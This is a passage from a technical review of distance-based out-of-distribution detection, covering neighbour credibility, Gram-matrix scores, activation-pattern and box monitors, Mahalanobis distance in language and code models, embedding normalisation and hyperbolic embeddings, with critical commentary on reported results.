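Suppose there are three layers and k is 5. For an ordinary picture of a cat, 3, 4 and 5 of the neighbours might be cats in the first, second and third layers, so the count of neighbours that are not cats is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. For another input, 1, 2 and 5 of the neighbours are cats, and the count is 7. If 8 of 100 held-out examples have a count of 7 or more, and no other label gives the second input a lower count, its credibility is 8%. The last layer alone would not have distinguished the two inputs, because all five neighbours there are cats for both.

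Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours and tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. It was about as accurate as the underlying networks, with 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, for example. For rotated or otherwise transformed images and for images from unknown classes, average credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary networks' confidence was 20% to 50%. Credibility and confidence are on different scales. To accept 95% of ID inputs, a user would set the credibility threshold at about 5%, so an average below 10% is not enough to work out how many OOD inputs the method would flag.

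Counting labels puts all layers on the same scale, since each count runs from 0 to k. But if all the neighbours share a label, the count doesn't depend on how far away they are, and neither does Mandelbaum and Weinshall's confidence. The method would give the point (−60, 0) full credibility unless its neighbours in an earlier layer had mixed labels. It also has to store the training activations of every layer. The early layers in these experiments had tens of thousands of activations, so Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search.

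### Correlations between channels

Averaging each channel over the image discards where the channel was active. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions in each of two images. A second channel has the same values in the first image and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the second. Both channels average 0.5 in both images, even though they are active at the same positions in the first image and at different positions in the second.

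Sastry and Oore keep this information by using *Gram matrices*. They arrange a layer's activations in a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position, and compute

G = F Fᵀ.

Each entry of G is the sum of the products of two channels' activations at each position. In the example, the entry for the two channels is 2 for the first image and 0 for the second. Sastry and Oore also use versions that raise every activation to a power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards, which makes large activations dominate. If the products at two positions are 4 and 1, the entry is 5 for p = 1 and almost exactly 4 for p = 10.

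From the training examples that the network assigns to each class, the method records the smallest and largest value of every entry. For a new input it uses the ranges of the predicted class. An entry inside its range adds nothing to the score. An entry outside adds its distance from the nearer limit, divided by the size of that limit, so with a range from 2 to 10, a value of 15 adds (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5. The method sums these deviations within each layer to get δ_ℓ(x), then divides by the layer's average deviation on held-out ID images:

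Δ(x) = Σ_ℓ δ_ℓ(x) / mean δ_ℓ.

The final score needs no OOD data and no learned weights. Sastry and Oore tested it on the networks that Lee and colleagues had released. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 19.2% for house numbers, 5.2% for TinyImageNet and 3.4% for LSUN, all far lower than for Lee and colleagues' detector when tuned on adversarial images. For TinyImageNet and LSUN, the Gram score also beat that detector when it was tuned on the same OOD dataset used in the test, though traces left by shrinking the images may have helped the Gram score there.

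The method did less well when the ID data were house numbers and the OOD data were CIFAR-10 images. Its FPR95 with the ResNet was 14.2%, compared with 1.6% for the tuned detector. Sastry and Oore also report that it performs poorly on near OOD, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. One would expect this of a score that relies mainly on early layers, because the two datasets contain the same kind of photographs and differ mainly in the objects shown.

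Calculating all the entries takes a lot of computation, since a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct pairs, counting each channel with itself. Sastry and Oore found that recording only the sum of each row, 512 numbers for this layer, changed the results by less than half a percentage point.

### On/off patterns and boxes

Software verification researchers have proposed similar monitors that do not use Euclidean distance. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early one for a layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. The monitor records each active unit as 1 and each inactive unit as 0, and stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images of each class. It accepts a new input if the input's pattern is within a chosen *Hamming distance* of a stored pattern for the predicted class.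 The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two patterns differ, so 11010 and 11000 are 1 apart.

The allowed distance has to be small. In a layer with 64 units, a limit of 1 adds 64 accepted patterns around each stored one, and a limit of 3 adds more than 43,000. A compact data structure called a binary decision diagram makes it practical to store such large sets.

An on/off pattern doesn't record the size of an activation, so values of 0.01 and 100 give the same pattern. In the small example, if the monitor records which coordinates are positive, the members of class 1 produce all four possible patterns, because their cloud is centred on the origin. The monitor would then accept every input, including Q.

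A box monitor, such as the one in *Outside the Box* (2019), instead records the smallest and largest value of each unit and flags any input that falls outside one of these ranges. With 1,000 training examples from class 1, the ranges would be roughly −6.5 to 6.5 and −1.6 to 1.6, so the monitor would accept P and flag Q at (0, 2). It would also accept (−6, 1.5) because both coordinates are within range, even though the combination is very rare and its squared Mahalanobis distance of 18 is greater than Q's 16. *Outside the Box* reduces the empty space inside the boxes by clustering each class's activations and drawing a box around each cluster. This would also separate the two clumps of the class "boat".

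False alarms become more common as the number of units grows. If a unit's range comes from m training examples, a new ID input falls outside it with probability 2/(m + 1), whatever the distribution. With 512 independent units, about 19% of ID inputs would fall outside at least one range if the ranges came from 5,000 examples, and about 64% if they came from 1,000. Users can enlarge the boxes to prevent this. The Gram score avoids the problem by adding up the sizes of the deviations and comparing the total with its usual value.

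*Interval monitors* record which of several intervals each unit's value falls into. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) shows that on/off patterns and ranges are both special cases of this method. But *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the Hamming distance between codes then no longer reliably reflects how far apart the intervals are. If the codes for four successive intervals are 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second interval to the third changes two digits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one.

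In *SENA* (2023), Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues compared a box monitor with their own Euclidean one, which is meant to detect wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs. Their method stores the penultimate-layer activations of correctly classified training images, keeping only the densest part of each class. It flags a prediction if the average distance to the stored examples of the predicted class is too large. In 16 tests with images from unknown classes, each method had the higher correlation between flagged and wrong predictions in eight. The box monitor did better in all four tests with handwritten digits as ID data.

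Boxes and Euclidean distance both did better than softmax confidence in nearly all of these tests. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as the unknown classes, the correlation was 0.41 for boxes, 0.38 for Euclidean distance and 0.27 for confidence. However, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold for confidence on the training data, where a classifier makes few errors and is unusually confident. This may have put confidence at a disadvantage.

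### Two layers and a centre loss

In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (May 2026), Rahul Ray tested whether adding an earlier layer improves the Mahalanobis distance. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and joined the channel averages of a middle layer (128 features) to those of the last layer (512 features). A small learned layer reduced the combined features to a vector of 512, which he scaled to length 1 before computing distances.

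A small network, the *calibration head*, computed the final score from the distance, the cosine similarity to the nearest class centre and the entropy of the softmax. Ray trained this head to separate CIFAR-10 images from 5,000 images of house numbers and 2,000 images of random noise. He tested the detector on other house numbers, new noise images and 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10. Of these three kinds of OOD data, only the CIFAR-100 classes were not in the head's training data.

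Some versions also used a *centre loss*, which adds the squared distance between each embedding and its class centre to the training objective, with a small weight. This pulls the embeddings of each class together. The table gives AUROCs, each from a single training run.

| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, centre loss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
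| Two layers, no centre loss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Last layer only, centre loss | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Two layers, centre loss, head trained without house numbers | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

Adding the middle layer improved detection of house numbers and noise but not of the CIFAR-100 classes. This fits the idea that earlier layers reveal unusual textures rather than unusual objects, but the differences are small. Over five runs of the version with two layers and centre loss, the standard deviation was 0.0085 for the average AUROC and 0.013 for the AUROC on house numbers alone.

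The same caution applies to the paper's main claim, that the centre loss harms detection. Adding the centre loss tripled the paper's measure of compactness, from 2.5 to 7.5, and lowered the average AUROC by 0.012. But Ray ran the version without centre loss only once, and one of the five runs with it reached 0.945, almost as high. The evidence is somewhat better for the CIFAR-100 classes, where the drop of 0.012 is about three times the standard deviation between runs. Ray suggests that very tight clusters compress the space between classes or make the covariance matrix unreliable. Mahalanobis distance divides by the within-class scatter, so tighter clusters alone would not bring OOD inputs closer. The training must also have drawn in some of the OOD inputs or distorted the clusters' shape.

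Leaving the house numbers out of the head's training made almost no difference. The paper's text reports a decline, but its table shows slight increases in both the average and the figure for house numbers.

The version without centre loss also did much better than neighbour distance, which averaged 0.897, and ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.679. We can't infer much from this about the value of using several layers, because Ray applied those two detectors to a less accurate network (it classified 87.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.1% for his own) and neither detector had a head trained on OOD examples.

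### Hidden states of language models

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token at every layer. Someone designing a detector therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer, or combine the tokens' hidden states.

Models such as BERT place a marker at the start of the text, and its hidden state can depend on every word. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so the last token is the natural choice to represent the whole text. However, its state may depend heavily on how the text ends. Averaging the states of all tokens avoids this, but makes the distance sensitive to the text's length.

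A Mahalanobis detector applied to averaged token activations can flag texts just for being short, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. Suppose the activations in a text vary independently around the text's own mean with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and these means vary between texts with a variance of 0.05 in each direction. The average over n tokens then has a variance of 0.05 + 1/n in each direction, which is 0.06 for texts of 100 tokens and 0.15 for texts of 10. A detector fitted to the longer texts gives them an average squared distance of 100, with a standard deviation of 14, but gives the short texts an average of 250. It would flag nearly all short texts, even those from the same source. Tokens in real texts depend on one another, which changes the size of the effect, but a test in which the OOD texts are shorter than the ID texts may still measure little besides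 length.

Topic and style cause a similar problem. Barkley and colleagues' test with film reviews, for example, does not show whether the distance depended on topic, style or length. None of these indicates whether a statement is true. A false sentence about a familiar film may lie closer to the training data than a correct one about chemistry. Comparing ID and OOD texts of equal length, and on the same topics where possible, helps show what a detector responds to.

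In 2022, Jie Ren and colleagues applied the relative Mahalanobis distance to models that summarise or translate. They averaged the hidden states of the input text, and separately those of the generated text, then fitted one Gaussian to the training domain and a broader one to a large general collection of text. The score is the difference between the distances to the two Gaussians, so effects such as text length cancel to the extent that they change both distances equally. This score detected texts from other domains better than the model's own probabilities did. Combining the score with those probabilities predicted the quality of the output better than either did alone, which suggests that the distance measured unfamiliarity more than quality.

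Artem Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) computed a Mahalanobis distance for each generated token in several layers, averaged each layer's distances over the text, and trained a linear regression on these averages to predict whether the output was correct. As in Lee and colleagues' detector, labelled examples determine how much each layer counts, but here the labels mark whether an output is correct. Averaging over tokens can hide one strange word in a long answer. Taking the maximum would reveal it but would penalise long answers. If 1% of ordinary tokens exceed a limit, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 10% for 10 independent tokens and 63% for 100.

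### Layer choice in a code model

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) compared all the layers of CodeBERT, a BERT-type model trained on program code. The data were 8,065 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The test set held 845 of these pairs. Just under half were ID, and the rest formed three OOD groups: kinds of repair not seen in training, software projects left out of training, and flaws disclosed in 2024.

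They took the hidden state of the start token at each layer, with and without whitening, and used its average cosine distance to the k nearest training examples as the OOD score. The best setting was layer 3 of CodeBERT without fine-tuning, with whitening and a single neighbour, which had an average AUROC of 0.739 over the three OOD groups. The best result without whitening, over all layers and versions of the model, was 0.710. Using 10 neighbours instead of one lowered the best AUROC to 0.676, and 100 lowered it to 0.598. A simplified Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations between features, reached only 0.547.

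The table gives the best AUROC at selected layers. The figures for single groups may come from different settings, so they do not always average to the second column.

| Layer | Average of three groups | New kinds of repair | New projects | Later flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 0.739 | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.793 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
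| 12 | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.748 | 0.729 |

At layer 0, which the table leaves out, the AUROC was 0.500 for every group. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that this layer carries no signal, but a simpler explanation is that they measured distances using the start marker. Tokens have not yet exchanged any information at layer 0, so the start marker has the same vector in every text and all distances are equal. Averaging the other tokens' vectors at that layer might well have given a better result.

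New projects and later flaws were easiest to detect around layers 3 and 4, while new kinds of repair were easiest at layer 10. Projects differ in naming and coding conventions, which early layers may represent better than late ones. But the differences between layers are modest, and sampling error alone is around 0.02 for each figure because each OOD group has only about 240 to 360 functions. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same OOD groups on which they report its performance. The evidence for whitening is a little stronger, because whitening also raised the average over all layers and models from 0.576 to 0.613. The original model's lead over the best fine-tuned one, 0.739 against 0.735, is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning damages the geometry.

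They also tested whether distance predicts errors. When they sorted the test functions into ten equal groups by distance, a fine-tuned CodeBERT classified 83.4% correctly in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest. Over all functions, however, distance ranked errors above correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.593, and of 0.556 for the errors of a separate, larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Later flaws lay farthest from the training data, but accuracy was lower on new projects (51.7%) than on later flaws (57.4%).

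Comparing distances to the two classes helped predict one kind of error, where the classifier reports a flaw in a repaired function. Ievtushenko and colleagues compared each repaired function's distance to its ten nearest flawed training examples with its distance to its ten nearest repaired ones. The classifier made this error on 9.4% of the functions in the tenth relatively farthest from the flawed examples, and on 58.8% in the tenth relatively closest.

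## How the scores depend on Euclidean geometry

Training shapes a classifier's embedding only through the class scores, and many different embeddings produce the same scores. The distance between two inputs can differ greatly from one of these embeddings to another. Distance-based detection may therefore flag different inputs as out-of-distribution for two networks that make identical predictions.

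### Same predictions, different distances

The last layer of a classifier computes the class scores as Wz + b, where z is the embedding. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every embedding by Az, and replace the weights W by WA⁻¹. The new scores are

(WA⁻¹)(Az) + b = Wz + b,

so every score, probability and prediction stays the same.

In the small example, let A stretch the second axis fourfold. P stays at (2.5, 0), at distance 2.5 from the centre of class 1. Q moves from (0, 2) to (0, 8), so its distance rises from 2 to 8 and the Euclidean ranking of the two points reverses. Q's squared Mahalanobis distance doesn't change. It was (2/0.5)² = 16, and the stretch also raises the standard deviation along that axis from 0.5 to 2, which gives (8/2)² = 16 again. The same holds for any invertible A, because the covariance matrix of the new embeddings is AΣAᵀ and

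(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Training favours some coordinates over others because it starts from small random weights and often penalises large ones. This may be why Euclidean distance works as well as it does, but the classifier's accuracy gives no information about how well the distance works.

The table shows which changes to the embeddings preserve the ranking of inputs if the builder refits the detector on the changed training embeddings and the last layer undoes any linear map. A change of norms multiplies each embedding by a positive number, which can differ between embeddings.

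| Score | Rotation | Rescaling the axes | Any invertible linear map | Change of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to a centre or neighbour, trust score | yes | no | no | no |
| Cosine distance to neighbours | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mahalanobis distance (class-based, marginal or relative) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling to length 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
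| Box monitor | no | yes | no | no |
| On/off patterns | no | yes, by positive factors | no | yes |
| Softmax confidence | yes | yes | yes | no |

No score is invariant to all four changes. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 removes the effect of the norms, but the Mahalanobis distance is then no longer invariant to linear maps, because the factor by which A changes a vector's length depends on the vector's direction.

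Common implementations also lose some of this immunity because they add a small number ε to every variance to make the covariance matrix invertible. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses ε = 10⁻⁵ on embeddings of length 1. The variances of 512 such features add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.002, so ε makes little difference to a typical direction. But it halves the contribution of a direction whose variance is 10⁻⁵. Stretching that direction a hundredfold before computing the distance would raise its variance to 0.1 and restore nearly all of its contribution.

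### Angles and norms

For two vectors u and v at an angle θ, multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ.

If both have length 1, this becomes 2 − 2 cos θ, which is why Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours identically.

The equivalence requires class centres to have length 1 too. The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1, and it is shortest for classes whose members point in very different directions. Suppose a tight class has an average of length 0.9 and a loose class has one of length 0.5. An input 40° from the first average and 38° from the second is closer to the loose class by angle. Its squared Euclidean distances to the two averages are 0.43 and 0.46, so it is closer to the tight class by distance.

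Angles also depend on where the origin is. Adding the same vector c to every embedding and subtracting Wc from b leaves all predictions and all Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances unchanged, but it changes the angles. If c is (10, 0) in the small example, P lies in the same direction as the centre of class 1, and Q is 11° away. If c is (0, 10), Q lies in the same direction as the centre, and P is 14° away. Cosine distance therefore ranks the two points in opposite orders for these two choices of c.

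Whether the norm itself helps identify OOD inputs depends on the network. In many image classifiers, OOD inputs have shorter embeddings. *MOOD*, the materials benchmark, tests the norm alone as a detector for networks that predict a quantity instead of a class, and reports a mean AUROC of 0.500. It treats shorter embeddings as more likely ID, the opposite of the usual convention for classifiers. Reversing the sign would still give a mean of 0.500, although the norm may work in one direction or the other on individual datasets.

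*GEODE* (2026) examines a case where distances depend only on the norms of the embeddings. If an OOD embedding lies entirely in directions that the last layer ignores, and the ID embeddings lie entirely in directions it uses, the OOD embedding is perpendicular to every ID embedding. By Pythagoras, its squared distance to any ID embedding is then the sum of their squared norms. The paper concludes that neighbour distance becomes uninformative in this case, and reports an AUROC of 0.144 for features that come close to it. But equal distances do not explain an AUROC so far below 0.5, because if the ID examples form tight clusters, as the paper assumes, an OOD input that is equally far from all of them should be easy to detect.

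### When the norms break the Gaussian assumption

Müller and Hein wanted to explain why the more accurate of two strong image classifiers was worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs by Mahalanobis distance. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2%. A ViT trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation, classifies 84.5% correctly, and its FPR95 was only 31.3%.

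Müller and Hein traced the difference to the norms. If a class follows a high-dimensional Gaussian, the norms of its members hardly vary, because distances concentrate. They drew artificial embeddings from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2 and compared their norms with the real ones. The real norms varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian. The augreg model's norms were roughly as the Gaussians predicted.

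To test whether the classes share a covariance matrix, they computed for each class i

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2),

where Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of the class and Σ the pooled one. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀAu is the relative difference between the class's variance and the pooled variance along a whitened direction. The average of its square over all directions is

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)),

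where d is the number of features and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If a class had twice the pooled variance in every direction, A would be the identity matrix and the result would be 1. Averaged over classes, SwinV2 scored 0.26, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 50%. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 lowered this to 0.12, or about 35%. For DeiT3, another image classifier, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.15. The augreg model stayed at 0.05.

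Differences in embedding length between classes can distort a pooled covariance matrix, and scaling every embedding to length 1 can correct this. Suppose one class has embeddings of length 10 with a spread of 1, and an equally common class has embeddings of length 40 with a spread of 4. The pooled standard deviation is 2.9, so an OOD embedding of length 10 that lies 5 from the centre of the first class is only 1.7 pooled standard deviations away, and the detector accepts it. After scaling, both classes have a spread of 0.1 and the OOD embedding lies 0.5 from the centre of the first class, or five standard deviations.

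As expected, with SwinV2, short embeddings got low OOD scores and long ones got high scores, whether or not the input was ID. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the embeddings of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. The effect also explains some failures on plain black or single-colour pictures, which activate the network weakly and so have short embeddings. On 17 sets of such synthetic images, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 10% or more on ten sets with SwinV2 and on 14 with a ViT based on CLIP. After scaling, the FPR95 was below 10% on all 17 sets with both models.

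The remedy, called *Mahalanobis++*, scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the class centres, the covariance matrix and the distances. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the ID data.

| Network and score | Raw embeddings | Scaled to length 1 |
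|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models, Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Average of 44 models, relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-Base with augreg, Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-Large with augreg, Mahalanobis | 21.0% | 23.9% |

The average improvement of 7.6 percentage points is not due to a few extreme cases. It is still 6.6 points without the contrastively trained ResNet-50, which improved the most. On NINCO, the average improvement was 10.9 points. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

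Scaling made the plain Mahalanobis distance worse for only three of the 44 models, the last three in the table. The two ViTs already had well-behaved norms, so scaling had little to correct and may have removed useful information. Scaling also made the relative distance worse for the same two ViTs, and considerably worse for three ResNets. For the ResNet-101, FPR95 rose from 55.6% to 66.8%. Scaling the embeddings is therefore a poor default when using the relative distance with a ResNet.

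Scaling also left part of the problem unsolved. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SwinV2's detector wrongly rejected images from 634 classes before scaling and 728 after. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 images per class, so if each image had the same 5% chance of rejection, about 923 of the 1,000 classes would lose at least one image. The gap between 728 and 923 suggests that a single covariance matrix still suits some classes better than others.

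### Shrinking the norms by a chosen amount

Instead of choosing between raw and normalised embeddings, one can reduce the differences in norm partially. Janiak and colleagues use the map

z ↦ z / ‖z‖^β,

which keeps the direction and changes the norm from r to r^(1−β). With β = 0 the embedding stays as it is, and with β = 1 every vector gets length 1. With β = 0.5, norms of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4, so their ratio falls from four to two. A negative β exaggerates the differences.

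Values of β above 1 reverse the order of the norms, although Janiak and colleagues describe them as a stronger contraction. With β = 2, norms of 10 and 20 become 0.1 and 0.05, so the larger is still twice the smaller. Only such ratios matter, because the detector recomputes its covariance matrix after the map. β = 2 therefore brings the norms no closer together than β = 0.

They choose β from ID data using two quantities. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, m, which they estimate from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours and average over the dataset. The second describes how quickly the within-class scatter falls off from one direction to the next. They sort the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the within-class scatter matrix and fit a straight line to their logarithms,

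log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i.

If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, the slope s is about −0.01. With m = 20, m|s| is about 0.2.

Among models with raw embeddings, those with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, where embeddings that vary in few directions locally need more compact classes. But the product cannot determine how well the Mahalanobis distance works. Whitening the embeddings would set s and the product to zero for every network without changing any Mahalanobis distance. The correlation must therefore come from regularities in the coordinates that training tends to produce.

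Janiak and colleagues choose β by looking for the most pronounced peak or trough in the product as β varies from −2 to 2. They average the products at the two ends of this range and select the β whose product differs most from that average. If the products at β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 were 3, 4, 6, 7 and 5, the average of the ends would be 4 and the rule would select β = 1. The curve usually has a peak, so the rule usually selects the *highest* product, even though the lowest product was best in the comparison across models. They acknowledge that the two relationships need not agree.

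To explain why the rule might work, they write the squared Mahalanobis distance as the product of the squared Euclidean distance to the centre and a stretch factor, which is larger when the variances in the direction of the deviation are smaller. In the small example, P's 1.56 is 6.25 × 0.25 and Q's 16 is 4 × 4. They then try to predict how strongly the logarithm of the score varies among ID inputs as β changes, using m, s and a measure of how far the logarithms of the variances depart from a straight line. Across models, the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual variation was only about 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so the explanation fits some models well and others hardly at all.

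The table gives the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance over the same five OOD datasets. The larger set of models includes the smaller one.

| Models | Raw (β = 0) | Length 1 (β = 1) | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

For five of the 12 models, the chosen β did not improve on the better of the two fixed settings. These were ViT-Base and DeiT3-Base trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViT-Base and ViT-Large pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and EVA02-Base fine-tuned first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K. The chosen β also brought no improvement for six of the nine additional models: DINOv2, a small ViT, EVA02-Large, a DeiT3-Base for larger images, and the versions of BEiTv2 and EVA02-Base fine-tuned only on ImageNet-21K. For EVA02-Large, it was clearly worse than the raw embeddings, with an FPR95 of 40.2% against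 37.0%.

Most of the advantage over length 1 in the smaller set comes from the two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Both use augreg, the recipe with which scaling also made results worse in Müller and Hein's tests. Compared with length 1, the chosen β lowered the FPR95 of each by 2.9 points, and that of the other ten models by about 0.2 points on average. Knowing whether to normalise each of the 12 models would give an average of 35.5%, compared with 35.3% from the full procedure. Comparing the norms with those of simulated Gaussians might therefore achieve most of the improvement, although nobody appears to have tested this as a rule for deciding when to normalise.

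The best β also varied between OOD datasets for the same model, so no single value chosen from ID data can be best for all of them.

### Distances in curved spaces

The *geodesic* distance between two points on a surface is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, it equals the angle θ between the points, measured at the centre, while the straight-line distance is 2 sin(θ/2). Both increase with θ, so replacing one with the other never changes which neighbour is nearest to an input or how a detector ranks inputs by their distance to it.

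A flat subspace can accept OOD inputs if the training embeddings lie on a curved surface. If they form a circle, for example, an input at its centre is far from all of them but lies in the same plane. *Quadric Hypersurface Intersection for Manifold Learning in Feature Space* (2021) fits several quadratic equations to the training embeddings, such as x² + y² − 1 = 0 for the circle, and scores an input by its average approximate distance to the surfaces that these equations define. This assumes that the data lie close to the intersection of the surfaces. As with a flat subspace, an input can lie on the fitted surfaces but far from any training example.

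*Hyperbolic* space suits data with a tree structure. The number of branches in a tree can double at every level, and the room in hyperbolic space likewise grows exponentially with the distance from the centre. A common model of this space is the Poincaré ball, the inside of a sphere of radius 1 with the distance

d(x, y) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ).

Distances grow rapidly towards the edge. A point halfway out, at radius 0.5, is 1.10 from the centre, while one at radius 0.9 is 2.94 away and one at radius 0.99 is 5.29 away.

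In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) place the known classes near the edge of such a ball. They start from a tree of classes, in which dogs and cats might both come under mammals, and position the classes so that the hyperbolic distance between any two matches the number of steps between them in the tree. An extra term keeps all nodes at the same level of the tree equally far from the centre, because earlier methods pushed small branches inwards. They then train the network to map each image close to its class. OOD inputs should land between the classes or near the centre.

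Kasarla and colleagues report that this outperformed networks with the same architecture and training images across 13 datasets and 13 detection scores. This evidence is broad, but the method also uses the class hierarchy, which an ordinary classifier doesn't get. To measure the benefit of curvature alone, a Euclidean network would need the same hierarchy. Kasarla and colleagues cite a study in which tree distances made a Euclidean embedding more robust. In their introduction, Kasarla and colleagues list the Mahalanobis distance among the scores that carry over to hyperbolic space, but they leave it out of the evaluation because it assumes Euclidean features. The results therefore do not show that the method beats a well-fitted Mahalanobis distance.

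The formula is also unsuitable for replacing Euclidean distance in an ordinary network after training. The usual map into the ball turns a vector of length r into one of length tanh(r). For r = 20, a computer rounds this to exactly 1, where the distance is infinite. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise builds the geometry into training, using both a spherical and a hyperbolic projection of the same network.

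The *Fisher–Rao* distance compares probability distributions instead of points. It is the length of the shortest path between two distributions within a chosen family, where each small step counts for more the easier it is to tell the distributions at its two ends apart. For softmax outputs p and q, it is

2 arccos( Σ_y √(p_y q_y) ),

with the sum running over the classes. With two classes, moving from a probability of 50% to 60% covers a distance of 0.20, while moving from 90% to 100% covers 0.64. This version depends only on the classifier's outputs, so linear maps that the last layer undoes have no effect on it. For the same reason, it misses Q's unusual second coordinate.

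Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, combined this distance with a second version for the activations of several layers, which treats each feature as an independent Gaussian. If an input and a class have the same standard deviation σ in a feature and their values differ by tσ, the distance in that feature is

√2 arccosh(1 + t²/4).

The squares of these distances add up over the features. For small t, each distance is close to t, so the score resembles a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. Large deviations count for less, so ten standard deviations in one feature add 31 to the sum instead of 100. In the small example, P scores 1.5 and Q scores 10.5, the same order as with the Mahalanobis distance.

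Gomes and colleagues argue that the Fisher–Rao distance is most useful when OOD data differ from ID data in spread as well as average. But a single embedding has no spread, so the detector needs actual or artificial OOD data to estimate one. They report that the share of OOD inputs detected at the usual threshold was 11.2% higher than with Lee and colleagues' detector when they tuned on OOD data, but only 2.5% higher when they tuned on adversarial images. The method also adds the class scores to the layer distances, so even the smaller gain may not come from the new distance.

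### Closer to a class, but no better ranked

Normalisation and curved spaces both change the embedding to try to make ID inputs fit the known classes better. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows why a better fit is not enough to separate them from OOD inputs. Suppose an ID input lies 1.0 from its class and an OOD input lies 1.2 away. If a change to the embedding moves them to 0.9 and 0.8, both are closer to the class, but the detector now ranks them in the wrong order.

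AUROC is the share of pairs of one ID and one OOD input that the score ranks correctly. If there are no ties, changing the score changes the AUROC by the share of pairs it corrects minus the share it spoils. No change to the score can therefore improve the AUROC for all possible data. If the change reverses the order of any two inputs, it lowers the AUROC for some ID and OOD distributions. If it reverses no order, the AUROC stays the same. This applies both to scaling embeddings and to adjusting β.

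Wang and Xiao tested this by scaling embeddings to length 1 and moving each new one in steps toward selected training examples. They scored it by its highest similarity to any class along the path. The best number of steps raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.008 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but on ImageNet-1K every number of steps they tried lowered it, by at least 0.016 for near OOD and 0.031 for far OOD.

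In a second version, only the class with the strongest similarity attracted the embedding. With five steps, a setting selected on part of ImageNet-1K, AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.729 on the held-out part. With the same setting, it fell from 0.894 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10, from 0.843 to 0.838 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.881 to 0.875 on ImageNet-200. It fell in all nine runs, although the attraction worked as intended and none of the 20,205 traced paths ended at a different class.

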